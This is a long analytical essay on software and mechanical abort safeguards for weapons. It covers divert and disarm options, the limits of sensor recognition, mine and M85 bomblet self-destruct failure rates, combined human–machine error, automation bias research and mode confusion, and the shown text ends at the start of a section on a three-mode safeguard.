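### Four ways to call off a strike

In practice, "abort" can mean any of these:

- *Fly on and wait.* The weapon breaks off its approach and circles until it gets a new order or runs out of fuel.
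- *Divert.* The weapon steers to a point that planners chose before launch. Storm Shadow, a British and French cruise missile, can fly on to a preset crash point if its camera does not find the expected target.
- *Disarm.* The fuze stays safe, or returns to a safe state, and the weapon hits the ground without exploding.
- *Self-destruct.* The warhead explodes early, usually in the air.

None of these methods is harmless. Waiting only postpones the problem. A disarmed 250-kilogram bomb that lands at 250 metres per second still has about as much energy as a ten-tonne lorry at 140 kilometres an hour. In Libya in 2011, French pilots dropped bombs filled with concrete on armoured vehicles because the impact alone was enough to wreck them. A disarmed bomb also leaves its explosive in the ground for somebody to dig out.

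Self-destruction leaves less to dig out of the ground but scatters fragments over anyone underneath, so it suits small projectiles high in the air. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), the report of an expert meeting, describes C-RAM, a gun system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells aimed at a base. Rounds that miss destroy themselves to reduce the risk to people below. The commander can switch the gun off at any time, but this doesn't stop rounds already in the air. A speaker at the meeting said nobody had reported collateral damage in 11 years.

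Either planners or software must pick where a diverted weapon crashes. If planners pick the point in advance, they have to check it as carefully as they check a target, and it may no longer be empty when the weapon arrives. Letting software pick the point in flight means letting it choose where a heavy and possibly live weapon will hit, which goes beyond a safeguard's job of stopping what a person ordered.

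The options also depend on the weapon. A loitering munition is a small drone with a built-in warhead that circles over an area until it attacks.

| Weapon | Time available | Ways to abort | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loitering munition | Often many minutes | Circle, divert or, in some models, land | The battery or fuel runs out with explosive on board |
| Guided missile | Seconds to minutes | Divert while it has enough speed, disarm or self-destruct | It crashes, often at high speed |
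| Falling bomb | Perhaps half a minute | Steer a limited distance if it has guidance, or disarm | It comes down fairly near the target |

Crews can already divert some bombs after release. With a laser-guided bomb, they can move the laser spot off the target, and the bomb will follow it. But a person has to notice an ambulance, for example, and react. To do this instead, software needs a clear view of the ambulance while the weapon can still turn away.

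### Recognising an emblem in time

Suppose that a missile's camera has 640 pixels across a 10-degree field of view, and that the ambulance has a red cross 2 metres wide. Ten degrees is about 0.175 radians, so each pixel covers about 0.00027 radians. At a distance of *R* metres the cross spans an angle of about 2/*R* radians, and the number of pixels across it is

(2/*R*) / 0.00027.

That gives about 4 pixels at 2 kilometres and 15 at 500 metres. Under the Johnson criteria, an old rule of thumb, a person viewing a sensor image needs roughly 2 pixels across an object to detect it, 8 to recognise its type and 13 to identify it. Software may do better or worse than a person, but four blurred pixels provide little detail for telling a red cross from a red tarpaulin.

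A missile flying at 250 metres per second covers the last 500 metres in 2 seconds. If it accelerates sideways at *a* for a time *t*, it moves ½*at*² off its original path. At 20 metres per second squared, about twice the acceleration of gravity, it moves ½ × 20 × 2², or 40 metres, in those 2 seconds.

| Distance | Pixels across the cross | Time left | Sideways movement | Movement after a half-second delay |
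|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 m | 4 | 8 s | 640 m | 563 m |
| 1,000 m | 7 | 4 s | 160 m | 123 m |
| 500 m | 15 | 2 s | 40 m | 23 m |
| 250 m | 29 | 1 s | 10 m | 3 m |

Halving the distance to the target doubles the pixels across the cross but cuts how far the missile can divert to a quarter. Waiting for a clearer picture therefore leaves much less room to divert. Checking the picture several times, as a designer might do to avoid false aborts, also reduces that room. Ten checks a tenth of a second apart take about one second, after which a missile that started checking at 500 metres can divert only 10 metres.

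Even the full 40 metres would only keep the missile from hitting the ambulance directly. A large warhead can kill people in the open at that distance, so the missile would have to disarm as well as turn. In the farm example, a missile that turned 40 metres to one side of the yard might hit the farmhouse.

A narrower lens helps somewhat. With a 5-degree view, the cross spans 15 pixels at 1 kilometre, which leaves 4 seconds and 160 metres. But the camera covers a strip about 87 metres wide at that distance instead of 175, so it may miss an ambulance coming up the road from the side.

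Slower flight helps much more. A drone flying at 50 metres per second has 10 seconds left when it is 500 metres from its target. Even if it can accelerate sideways at only 5 metres per second squared, it can move 250 metres off course in that time, and an operator watching the video might have time to confirm what the software has flagged. MinAI, the proposal that a weapon abort when it detects an unexpected protected object, is therefore more plausible for a loitering munition than for a fast missile with the same camera.

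### What a weapon does when the radio link drops

An operator can call off a weapon only if the order reaches it. Hills, distance and jamming can cut the link, so designers have to decide beforehand whether the weapon will then continue, return or abort.

A weapon that *continues* under jamming can still carry out its attack, but nobody can stop it if an ambulance arrives. One that *returns* avoids the attack and saves the munition, but it needs enough fuel, a way to navigate and somewhere to land, and it may bring a live warhead back over its own side's troops. One that *aborts* prevents strikes the operator would have called off, but also all those the operator would have allowed.

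Suppose the link drops in 200 of 1,000 launches and one attack in a hundred should be called off in flight. If the two are unrelated, about 2 of the 200 attacks that lose the link should be called off. A rule to abort whenever the link drops would stop those 2, but also 198 sound attacks. It would also give the enemy a reason to jam more, because jamming would then stop attacks. Both sides in the war in Ukraine have responded to jamming with drones that keep homing on a chosen target after the link is lost.

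The United States once decided not to field a weapon that had passed its tests, partly because of this problem. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) describes the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, or LOCAAS, which could fly 70 miles and search 62 square miles for missile launchers. It chose its own targets from a stored library, so it was more autonomous than the weapons discussed here. Officials worried about unintended attacks, especially if the weapon searched a larger area or for longer. According to Work, a former American deputy defence secretary, a data link could have let the weapon ask an operator for guidance, but it would have added cost and new vulnerabilities.

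Under the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, if a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform lost communications, it could not select and engage a target that no operator had chosen. It could still finish an attack on a target that an operator had chosen, regardless of how long ago.

When a weapon loses its link, the time since an operator last checked the target seems a better guide to whether it should abort than the loss alone. If the link drops three seconds before impact, the operator has just looked at the target and little is likely to have changed. If it drops ten minutes before impact, the farmyard could be full of people by the time the weapon arrives. The commander could set a time limit before launch, so that the weapon continues in the first case and aborts in the second. A jammer could still protect a target by cutting the link early enough, but jamming at the last moment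 would not make the weapon abort.

### Mines that must destroy themselves

Some treaties also require an automatic safeguard that takes effect within a set time. In 1907, Hague Convention VIII banned unanchored contact mines at sea unless they became harmless within an hour of leaving the control of whoever laid them. A person also lays land mines, and an automatic function can later disable them, though they are not supervised weapons because nobody watches most of them. The United Nations' *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1996), usually called Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, sets numerical limits for the automatic function. The protocol entered into force in December 1998 and has 106 parties, according to the United Nations.

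Three mechanisms can stop a mine from working. *Self-destruction* destroys the mine, usually by exploding it. *Self-neutralization* makes it inoperable. *Self-deactivation* also makes it inoperable, but does so when a component irreversibly runs out, such as the battery that powers its fuze.

The strictest rules cover anti-personnel mines that artillery or aircraft scatter from a distance. Designers must ensure that no more than 10 per cent of activated mines fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a back-up self-deactivation feature, so that no more than one in a thousand activated mines still works as a mine after 120 days. If 100 out of 1,000 mines fail to destroy themselves, the back-up must therefore disable at least 99 of them.

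A mine can be made harmless by a self-destruct charge or by its battery running out, and the two mechanisms fail in different ways. The charge has to fire on the right day, whereas the battery goes flat even if everything else in the mine is broken. With the battery, the safe outcome is the default, as it is in a fuze that stays locked until it senses a launch.

The same limits apply to anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay by hand, unless the mines are in a marked, fenced and monitored area. For other scattered mines, mainly anti-vehicle ones, the protocol requires self-destruction or self-neutralization, with a back-up, only "to the extent feasible". States could also postpone the numerical limits for up to nine years for mines they had already made.

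The figures are requirements for design and construction, and the technical annex prescribes no test for them. Its percentages cover only mines that were activated, so a mine that never armed does not count as a failure even though it still contains explosive. The safeguard shortens the period of danger, but during its first month a mine that meets every limit will still explode under a child as it would under a soldier.

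### The M85 bomblet

Cluster munitions provide much better evidence of how self-destruction works in war. These are shells, rockets or bombs that open in the air and scatter smaller explosives, called submunitions or bomblets. Israel Military Industries (IMI) developed the M85 bomblet because older American ones had high dud rates, and many experts considered it the best available.

*M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) describes the M85 bomblet's self-destruct mechanism. A 155 mm artillery shell carries 49 of the bomblets and ejects them several hundred metres above the ground. The shell's spin throws a locking pin outward in each bomblet. A ribbon unfurls and unscrews the striker, and a slide moves the detonator into line beneath it. As the slide moves, it lights a slow-burning powder. The striker should set off the detonator when the bomblet lands. If the striker fails, the powder should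 set off the detonator 15 seconds after being lit, which is usually five to seven seconds after landing.

The M85's back-up mechanism depends heavily on the main one. If a collision in the air jams the slide, the powder never lights and the striker cannot work. Both mechanisms also use the same detonator, so a faulty detonator disables both. King and colleagues count at least 20 things that can go wrong before either mechanism is ready. If both fail, the M85, unlike a mine under Amended Protocol II, has no battery that will eventually run down and leave it inactive.

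Israel fired M85 bomblets into southern Lebanon during its 34-day war with Hezbollah in 2006. King and colleagues worked out failure rates at three sites by counting duds and estimating how many bomblets had landed there from shell parts. The British test results come from Human Rights Watch's *Israel and Cluster Munitions*.

| Test or site | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMI's claim, armed duds only | Not stated | Not stated | 0.06% |
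| British acceptance tests | 2,940 | 22 | 0.74% |
| British test in Norway, 2005 | 8,575 | 197 | 2.3% |
| Norwegian test, 2006 | 9,408 | 104 | 1.11% |
| Lebanon, east of Aytarun | At most 196 | At least 19 | At least 9.6% |
| Lebanon, south-east of Aytarun | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| Lebanon, Bafliyah | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

The three Lebanese sites together had 42 duds from about 392 bomblets, or nearly 11 per cent, roughly ten times the rate in the Norwegian test.

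The Norwegian trial barely tested the self-destruct device. The range was flat, hard gravel, which suits a fuze that fires on impact, and only 35 of the 9,408 bomblets armed and then failed to explode on landing. The device destroyed 26 of them, which reduced the overall failure rate from 1.38 to 1.11 per cent. The low figure that politicians quoted therefore mostly reflected the performance of the impact fuze. The device worked in 74 per cent of the 35 cases, too few for a firm estimate. British officials quoted by Human Rights Watch said the manufacturer's trials indicated that 97 per cent of armed bomblets would have a working self-destruct.

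About half of the duds in Lebanon were armed, so the back-up had failed in roughly 5 per cent of all the bomblets. If it worked as often there as in Norway, about 19 per cent of the bomblets must have needed it, and the dud rate without it would have been around 24 per cent. In that case, the back-up more than halved the number of duds but still left ten times as many as promised. It may also have worked much less often in Lebanon and made little difference. Nobody recorded which explosions it caused, so we cannot tell from the duds alone how often it worked.

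### Objections and replies

The sample would have missed any strike that left no duds, because clearance teams report places where they find them. The researchers confirmed M85s at 19 sites, studied six in detail and could calculate a dud rate at only three. At another site, a clearance group estimated a rate of 1.5 to 3 per cent after a brief visit and recommended a fuller search. Norwegian People's Aid, which published the study, campaigns against cluster munitions, although one author was the chief scientist of Norway's defence research establishment.

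Selection may well have raised the average, but it seems unlikely to explain a tenfold difference. At a failure rate of 1 per cent, four shells would leave about two duds, but the largest of the three sites had at least 19. The team also left out shells that had failed to open properly, and including them raises the rate at Bafliyah from 12.2 to 25 per cent. Conditions were also fairly good for the bomblets, because professional soldiers fired well-kept ammunition onto mostly hard ground.

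Israeli officials first denied that the army had used the weapon, telling the Jerusalem Post that it had not bought IMI's self-destructing bomblets (Katz, *Safer Israeli cluster bombs not used*). Rapoport (2006), in *Israel opted for cheaper, unsafe cluster bombs in Lebanon war*, attributes this to money, since American military aid paid for American bomblets. American bomblets did make up most of what Israel fired, but the Norwegian study includes photographs of M85s with the self-destruct device and carefully distinguishes them from a similar Israeli bomblet without one.

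The replies from officials and IMI do not explain the 42 duds. Officials later told Ynetnews that design faults or long storage had made some of the ammunition likely to produce duds, and that Israel was switching to the M85. IMI stood by its figure of less than 1 per cent. The Parliament of Australia's *Main findings* records IMI's argument to a 2007 Senate inquiry that bomblets with extremely low failure rates were legitimate weapons that armies could use responsibly.

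In a letter to the same inquiry, IMI compared its 0.06 per cent, which counts only armed duds, with 20 to 40 per cent for American bomblets, which counts all duds. That comparison would be reasonable if unarmed duds were safe, so Norwegian researchers tested some. They put 93 unarmed M85 duds in cement mixers for up to 30 minutes to imitate rough handling and transport. They had expected none to explode, but 18 did. A disarmed munition can therefore still be dangerous if nobody collects it.

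The argument over the M85 has returned as governments reconsider the 2008 treaty that bans most cluster munitions. Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of re-release* for the study rejects any claim that a bomblet can achieve a 1 per cent failure rate in combat. It adds that even at that rate, the bomblets of all types that Israel fired would have left roughly 40,000 duds in southern Lebanon. The group's *Record clearance of cluster munitions achieved* also maintains that no newer technology has disproved the findings. That may be true, but manufacturers should be the ones to publish combat results, and few armies go back to count their own duds.

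Underestimating the failure rate can also influence the decision to fire. British forces used 102,802 M85s in southern Iraq in 2003, and their commanders assumed that 0.74 per cent, or about 760, would fail. A Norwegian officer who worked there remembered finding two to four duds per shell, which would mean between 4,000 and 8,000 in total. His memory is much weaker evidence than the counts in Lebanon, but both suggest a higher failure rate. A commander who expects 760 duds will accept some strikes that he would refuse if he expected 8,000, so an overrated self-destruct device can lead to attacks that would not have happened without it.

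## How machine errors and human errors combine

A person has usually looked at the target and judged it lawful before a safeguard acts. The safeguard can only help with that person's mistakes, so its value depends on how often it makes the same ones. It also depends on whether people keep checking as carefully once they know a machine will check after them.

### Eight possible cases

Devitt and colleagues list the possibilities for a weapon fitted with MinAI. A target is either protected or not, and the operator and the software can each judge it rightly or wrongly. With a hard block, the eight cases turn out like this:

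| The target is | The operator's judgement | The software's label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | Protected | Protected | No attack |
| Protected | Protected | Not protected | No attack, thanks to the operator |
| Protected | Not protected | Protected | The software stops a wrongful attack |
| Protected | Not protected | Not protected | The weapon hits a protected target |
| Not protected | Protected | Protected | A lawful attack does not happen |
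| Not protected | Protected | Not protected | A lawful attack does not happen, because of the operator |
| Not protected | Not protected | Protected | The software stops a lawful attack |
| Not protected | Not protected | Not protected | The lawful attack goes ahead |

The weapon hits a protected target only if the operator and the software are both wrong about it, but a mistake by either one is enough to prevent a lawful attack. The software changes the result only when it prevents a wrongful attack by recognising something the operator missed, or when it wrongly blocks an attack on a target the operator judged correctly.

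The table's eight cases cover only operators who attack what they believe to be lawful targets. They leave out an operator who knows that a building is a hospital and wants to destroy it. A hard block might stop him, but he could override a soft one.

Devitt and colleagues also describe the safeguard as a safety net that "doesn't detract from anything that a human would do". That is true only if the operator judges as well with it as without it.

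### When both miss the same target

Suppose 1,000 protected objects come up as possible targets, and operators mistake 50 of them, or 5 per cent, for lawful ones. If the software misses 10 per cent of protected objects, and its errors are independent of the operators', it will miss 5 of those 50. The operators and software together then miss 0.5 per cent of the protected objects, a tenth of what the operators miss alone.

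Now suppose the operators and the software use the same camera, and the software misses 60 per cent of what the operators missed. Then both miss 30 of the 50, or 3 per cent of all the protected objects. The software may still miss only 100 of the 1,000 objects overall: these 30 and another 70 that the operators recognised. A manufacturer who tested the software alone would report 90 per cent detection in both cases, although the software prevents 45 wrongful attacks in the first case and 20 in the second.

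In general, the share of protected objects that both miss is

*h* × *m*ₕ,

where *h* is the share that operators miss and *m*ₕ is the share of *those* that the software misses too. How well the software does on objects the operators have already recognised makes no difference. A buyer may therefore do better with a weaker detector that uses a different sensor. If it missed 30 per cent of protected objects independently, only 15 of the 1,000 would get past both, half as many as with the shared camera.

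Mistakes overlap when they come from shared data, such as the thermal images at Kunduz or the outdated database entry at Minab.

Other mistakes come from what people expect to see. Larry Lewis, who co-wrote the eight-case table and studies civilian casualties at the American research organisation CNA, attributes about half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification. In an area with daily attacks on coalition forces, someone mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for men with weapons. Software might have caught the mistake if it came from expecting an attack, but would probably also have failed if the picture was too blurred to tell a sickle from a rifle.

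People can also learn a machine's mistakes. In one experiment in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people classified items with help from a biased AI and kept making its errors after the help ended. The experiment did not involve weapons, but if operators learn from a safeguard in the same way, their errors will start to overlap with the safeguard's, even if the two were independent at first.

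### Why most blocks would be false

Suppose commanders approve 10,000 strikes, including the operators' 50 mistakes. The software detects 90 per cent of the mistakes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 9,950 lawful targets. It therefore blocks 45 strikes correctly and about 498 wrongly, or about eleven false blocks for each correct one. With the shared camera, it correctly blocks only 20, and the ratio rises to about 25 to one.

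Devitt and colleagues expect natural error to cause false blocks only infrequently, and in this example the software lets 95 per cent of lawful strikes go ahead. But when a crew's strike is blocked, the chance that the block is right is only about 8 per cent.

There are so many false blocks because wrongful strikes are rare, and more careful operators would make such strikes rarer still. Better detection would barely change the ratio of false blocks to correct ones, because raising the detection rate from 90 to 99 per cent would stop only four or five more wrongful strikes. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5 to 0.5 per cent would prevent about 448 false blocks.

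The same software could look much better in a trial. If half the test images showed protected objects, about 95 per cent of its warnings would be right. In service that figure would fall to 8 per cent, entirely because protected objects are rarer among real targets than among the test images.

The figure of 50 in 10,000 is an illustration, and the published casualty figures do not give a real error rate to use in its place. Lewis's "about half" is a share of casualties, and so is the 17 per cent of American casualties that he found were caused by friendly fire during major combat in Iraq in 2003. Calculating an error rate from either figure would require knowing how many targets the same forces identified correctly.

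### How likely a mistake must be to justify a block

Let *P* be the probability that a target is protected, taking into account both the software's output and how rare such mistakes are. As before, *H* is the harm done by a wrongful attack and *C* is the harm done by a false block. The expected harm is *PH* if the strike goes ahead and (1 − *P*)*C* if the safeguard blocks it. Blocking is better when *PH* is larger than (1 − *P*)*C*, which means that

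*P* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

| Harm from a wrongful attack, compared with a false block | Block if the chance that the target is protected is above |
|---|---|
| 20 times as great | 5% |
| 5 times as great | 17% |
| Equal | 50% |
| A quarter as great | 80% |

In the example, when the software issues a warning, the target has about an 8 per cent chance of being protected. That justifies a block only if a wrongful attack is more than about 11 times as harmful as a false block. With the shared camera, the threshold rises to about 25 times.

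Galliott and Scholz left proportionality out of MinAI, but it returns when somebody sets the threshold, because any threshold implies a relative weight for the two kinds of harm. A programmer who leaves it at the software's default of 50 per cent has in effect decided that hitting an ambulance is no worse than losing an attack.

No single threshold for blocking a weapon suits every mission. A weak suspicion justifies blocking a strike on a parked truck, but the software should be nearly certain before it blocks a ship's defensive launch. Commanders could set the threshold for each mission, but a unit tired of false blocks could set it so high that the safeguard never acts.

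### What happens when operators can override

With a soft block, the result also depends on which blocks operators override. The table continues the example of 10,000 strikes, 50 of them mistakes, where machine and human errors are independent.

| Operators' behaviour | Wrongful strikes stopped | Lawful strikes stopped |
|---|---|---|
| They cannot override | 45 | 498 |
| They override 80% of all blocks | 9 | 100 |
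| They override 90% of false blocks and 20% of true ones | 36 | 50 |

Overriding four in five blocks indiscriminately removes many false blocks, but it also lets 36 of the 45 wrongful strikes go ahead. There are still eleven false blocks for each true one, so accuracy has not improved. A soft block is much better than a hard one if operators can tell true blocks from false ones.

The blocks that matter most are hard for an operator to judge correctly. An operator who has mistaken an ambulance for a rocket truck will probably make the same mistake when he looks at the same picture again, so he will override the block in good faith. He needs new information, such as a view from a different camera, a call to somebody on the ground or a close-up of what the software has flagged.

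Operators also learn from experience to override blocks. If 92 per cent of blocks are false, an operator who dismisses every one will be right 92 per cent of the time. Similarly, doctors commonly override more than half of the warnings they get from software that flags dangerous prescriptions. This evidence comes from a different setting, where the person ignoring the warning is not under fire, but it makes an override rate of 80 per cent seem quite possible.

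### Experiments on following a machine's advice

The calculations so far use a fixed error rate for the operator, but research on *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output or its silence instead of checking for oneself, gives reason to doubt that the rate is fixed. Psychologists distinguish errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine gave no warning. Errors of omission are the greater worry with a safeguard because it gives no signal before most attacks.

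Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran one experiment with 135 people in a laboratory and another with 423 online. Participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, and each image had a symbol marking enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

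When the robot disagreed, participants changed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 67.3 per cent in the second. In those trials their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent in the first experiment and from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent in the second. A human face and voice made little difference. In the second experiment, participants still changed their identification in 65.1 per cent of disagreements with a machine that simply answered in a text box.

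Some results are encouraging for safeguards. Participants were less willing to give up an identification of "ally" than one of "enemy". A safeguard only objects to firing, so operators may accept its objections more readily than they would a suggestion to attack.

In the experiments, participants who kept their answer after the robot agreed became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, even though its agreement meant nothing. Operators may become more confident in the same way if they take a safeguard's silence as agreement, but the experiments did not test silence.

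The high reversal rates partly reflect how hard the task was. Participants' average confidence in their first answers was only about 55 out of 100, and people who are close to guessing have little reason to stick to an answer. Holbrook and colleagues say the task does not resemble real military procedures.

People changed their minds less often in a larger study with a clearer task. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile from features such as the shape of the tail. Participants had seven or ten seconds to answer, and most then received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst. They changed their answer 23 per cent of the time.

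People's knowledge of AI also affected how often they changed their answers after AI advice. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI did so 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people who knew a little more and 16 per cent for those who knew the most. They interpret this as overconfidence among people with a little knowledge. But the advice was sometimes right, so these figures measure how much people relied on it, and some of that reliance was justified.

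### Evidence from military cadets

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education on the aircraft task. In the easier rounds, where participants could verify the answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. These are percentages of all trials in those rounds, including trials in which the advice was right. For trials in which the advice was wrong, the adjusted estimates are 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

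Training may explain the difference, but the study cannot show that it does. The cadets were volunteers, and they took the test in 2025, three years after the public did. They also did better in the practice rounds (77 per cent correct, against 52 per cent for the public), although the adjusted estimates account for this. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, which suggests that they paid attention to its stated reliability.

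Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This figure is hard to interpret as a measure of distrust because it seems to be a share of all the easier rounds with AI advice. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and AI advice in four-ninths of those rounds would give about 524 trials, close to the 516 in the results. In many of those trials, the advice would have matched the cadet's first answer, leaving nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may also keep an answer because they are confident in it, without distrusting the AI.

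The study, which is the best military comparison, could not measure errors of omission because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. These are the errors that a silent safeguard is most likely to encourage.

Advisers still seem to influence cadets who know them well. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American cadets spent three months working with a robot or a human adviser on military exercises. They then decided how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. After the adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which sacrificed all the civilians, 48 per cent changed their answer. The robot and the human had almost the same effect.

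The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer changed it again. No group answered the question again without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. Still, the result suggests that a warning just before an attack could influence an operator, and that a superior's message a moment later could undo it.

Evidence from real weapons is less systematic. Horowitz and Kahn describe the Patriot accidents of 2003, which killed three people, as a mixture of machine and human failures that began with an error in an automated aid. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) reports that Army investigators found that automation bias was a factor. The crews were supposed to restrain the machine, so the accidents show how automation can weaken human restraint, but not how crews behave when software is there to restrain them.

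Crews also make the opposite mistake of rejecting machine output that is correct. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew rejected what the ship's combat system showed.

### How pilots came to trust Auto GCAS

The best field evidence on trust in a military safeguard comes from Auto GCAS, which pulls a fighter out of a dive. Pilots disliked the idea at first. Air University's *performance wing team researches human machine trust* reports that Joseph Lyons, an Air Force researcher who studied them, said they came to appreciate the system because it saved lives and "does not interfere very often". Test pilots interviewed by Lyons, Ho and colleagues attributed their trust to training, the absence of nuisance activations, and recoveries that resembled what a pilot would do.

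Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, interviewed F-16 pilots during the first year of a longer study. They found that most pilots trusted Auto-GCAS about as much as it deserved and kept a healthy scepticism. Pilots tended to blame faults on the hardware. Activations did not harm a pilot's reputation, although the researchers had thought they might. This matters for weapons because a crew that expects ridicule whenever a safeguard blocks them has another reason to switch it off.

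Too little trust in automation can also cause deaths. *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides for air-accident investigators, pairs the long delay in fitting Auto GCAS with the 2015 crash of an American Black Hawk helicopter in the Gulf of Mexico. The crew became disoriented in fog at night. They had set up an automatic hover but engaged it far too late, and all 11 people on board died.

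The Auto GCAS studies show that sceptical professionals can learn to trust a safeguard to a sensible degree. But their trust grew from evidence that a recognition safeguard may not provide. Pilots hear about each rescue, and the rescued pilot can describe what happened. When a weapon turns away from an ambulance, the weapon's crew may see only a failed strike. They will remember the strikes that the safeguard blocked wrongly, but may not be able to tell when it blocked one correctly, because most correct blocks may look the same to them.

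### When operators check less carefully

Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people should have to think before they receive AI advice. They cite a meal-planning study in which such measures reduced overreliance. A block already comes after the operator has decided, so it cannot directly influence that decision. But the operator knows the software will check, and so may look less carefully.

This matters more when the errors overlap. In the earlier example, careful operators working alone miss 5 per cent of protected objects. If the software independently misses 10 per cent of whatever the operators miss, their own miss rate would have to rise to 50 per cent before the pair did worse than careful operators alone. With the shared camera, the software misses 60 per cent of what they miss, so a small loss of care that raised their miss rate from 5 to about 8.3 per cent could cancel the whole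 benefit.

That calculation assumes that the software misses the same share of the additional mistakes. If operators become careless about easy cases, such as a clearly marked ambulance in good light, the software may catch most of them. If it missed only 10 per cent of these, the operators could overlook another 20 per cent of protected objects before the benefit disappeared.

A better safeguard may lead operators to check it less carefully. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of automation bias when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. *The Development of Overtrust* explores how this could happen with an imaginary robot that feeds a cat while its owner is on holiday. Participants could phone home to check on the robot, but would miss a jungle trip if they did. After several successful feedings,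 the robot failed, and anyone who had skipped the call did not find out. The scenario is very different from operating a weapon, but an operator with a queue of targets also gives something up for each check.

The closest evidence from targeting is the report that, before the Minab strike, some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag old intelligence. Nobody has published a measurement of how much checking they stopped doing.

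### When commanders take more risks

People may also take more risks because they feel protected, which researchers call *risk compensation*. Most of the evidence comes from road safety, and it is mixed. In a Munich experiment in the 1980s, taxis with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as taxis without them, and their drivers drove more aggressively. Electronic stability control, by contrast, has greatly reduced fatal crashes. One possible reason is that drivers feel the benefit of better brakes every day but rarely notice stability control.

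Ho and colleagues found a possible sign of the same problem in fighter aircraft. They concluded that a cockpit cue showing when an automatic recovery is approaching could change how pilots fly on operations. For example, a pilot could use the cue to fly closer to the limit. Ho and colleagues did not measure any increase in risk.

For weapons, the simplest form of risk compensation is to approve more strikes. In the shared-camera example, the safeguard reduces wrongful strikes from 50 to 30 in every 10,000. If commanders responded by approving 17,000 strikes of the same kind instead of 10,000, about 51 would be wrongful, and the safeguard's benefit would be gone. With independent errors, only 5 in every 10,000 would be wrongful, so commanders would have to approve 100,000 strikes to lose the benefit.

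Protection can also increase without any of these effects. According to Lewis, international forces in Afghanistan changed their procedures from 2009 so that planners paid more attention to risks to civilians. For instance, they used surveillance before an operation to learn what normal civilian activity in the area looked like. Civilian casualties fell, with no apparent harm to the missions. Planners had more information before they decided and did not have to rely on a later check. If they had expected software to catch their mistakes, they might have seen less need for such slow work, leaving more mistakes for the software to catch.

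## Mode confusion: when the operator misreads what the safeguard is doing

An operator can know how reliable a safeguard is and still be wrong about whether it is on. Suppose a gunner has learned that his fire-control computer stops nine out of ten mistaken shots. Overnight, the computer restarts in a setting that only displays warnings. The gunner is still right about how reliable the computer was in its previous setting, but it will no longer stop any shots.

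This error is *mode confusion*. A mode is a setting that changes how a machine responds to the same input, and a mental model is a person's working idea of how the machine behaves. *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions* (Rushby, Crow and Palmer, 1999) describes mode confusion as a mismatch between the automation's operating mode and the one in the mental model that guides the pilot. In automation bias, by contrast, the operator may know exactly what the machine is doing but trusts it too much. Telling the gunner more about the software's error rate might correct excess trust, but it would not address the restart.

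Misreading a machine's mode can be fatal even when the machine works as designed. In 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, an airliner that had strayed far off its route, killing all 269 people on board. An international inquiry later concluded that the autopilot had held a constant heading instead of following the programmed route. The crew had either left it in heading mode or selected navigation mode when the aircraft was already too far from the route for that mode to take over. A safeguard can also fail in the second way, with its switch in the right position but its function inactive.

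### Evidence from airline cockpits

Much of the research on mode confusion is about airliners, whose autopilots gained many new modes in the 1980s. Sarter and Woods argue in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* that this flexibility makes more work for the pilot, who has to know more about the system to choose a mode and then keep track of which mode it is in and what it is doing.

Modes that change without a command from the pilot are the hardest to track. In 1990 an Airbus A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore, killing 92 people. The pilot had selected a lower altitude during the brief period when the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target, which also put the autopilot into a mode that idled the engines and did not apply the altitude limits he had programmed. The crew discovered this about ten seconds before impact, too late for the engines to recover.

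A simulator experiment in the early 1990s suggested that such confusion was common. Twenty airline pilots had to abandon a take-off, and 13 of them did not realise that the automatic throttle was controlling the engines. Only four handled the automation without error. Three could describe the active modes afterwards but had not used that knowledge at the time.

Later in the same flight, the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway vanished, and its marker disappeared from the display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at it. People are bad at noticing that something has disappeared. This matters for safeguards because a safeguard that stops working usually gives no sign of it.

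### A safeguard with three modes

Consider a gun whose computer looks for protected people and objects, using a daylight camera and a thermal camera. It has three modes:

- In *enforce*, it blocks a shot at anything it labels as protected.
- In *advise*, it displays a warning, but the shot goes ahead.
- In *off*, it does nothing.

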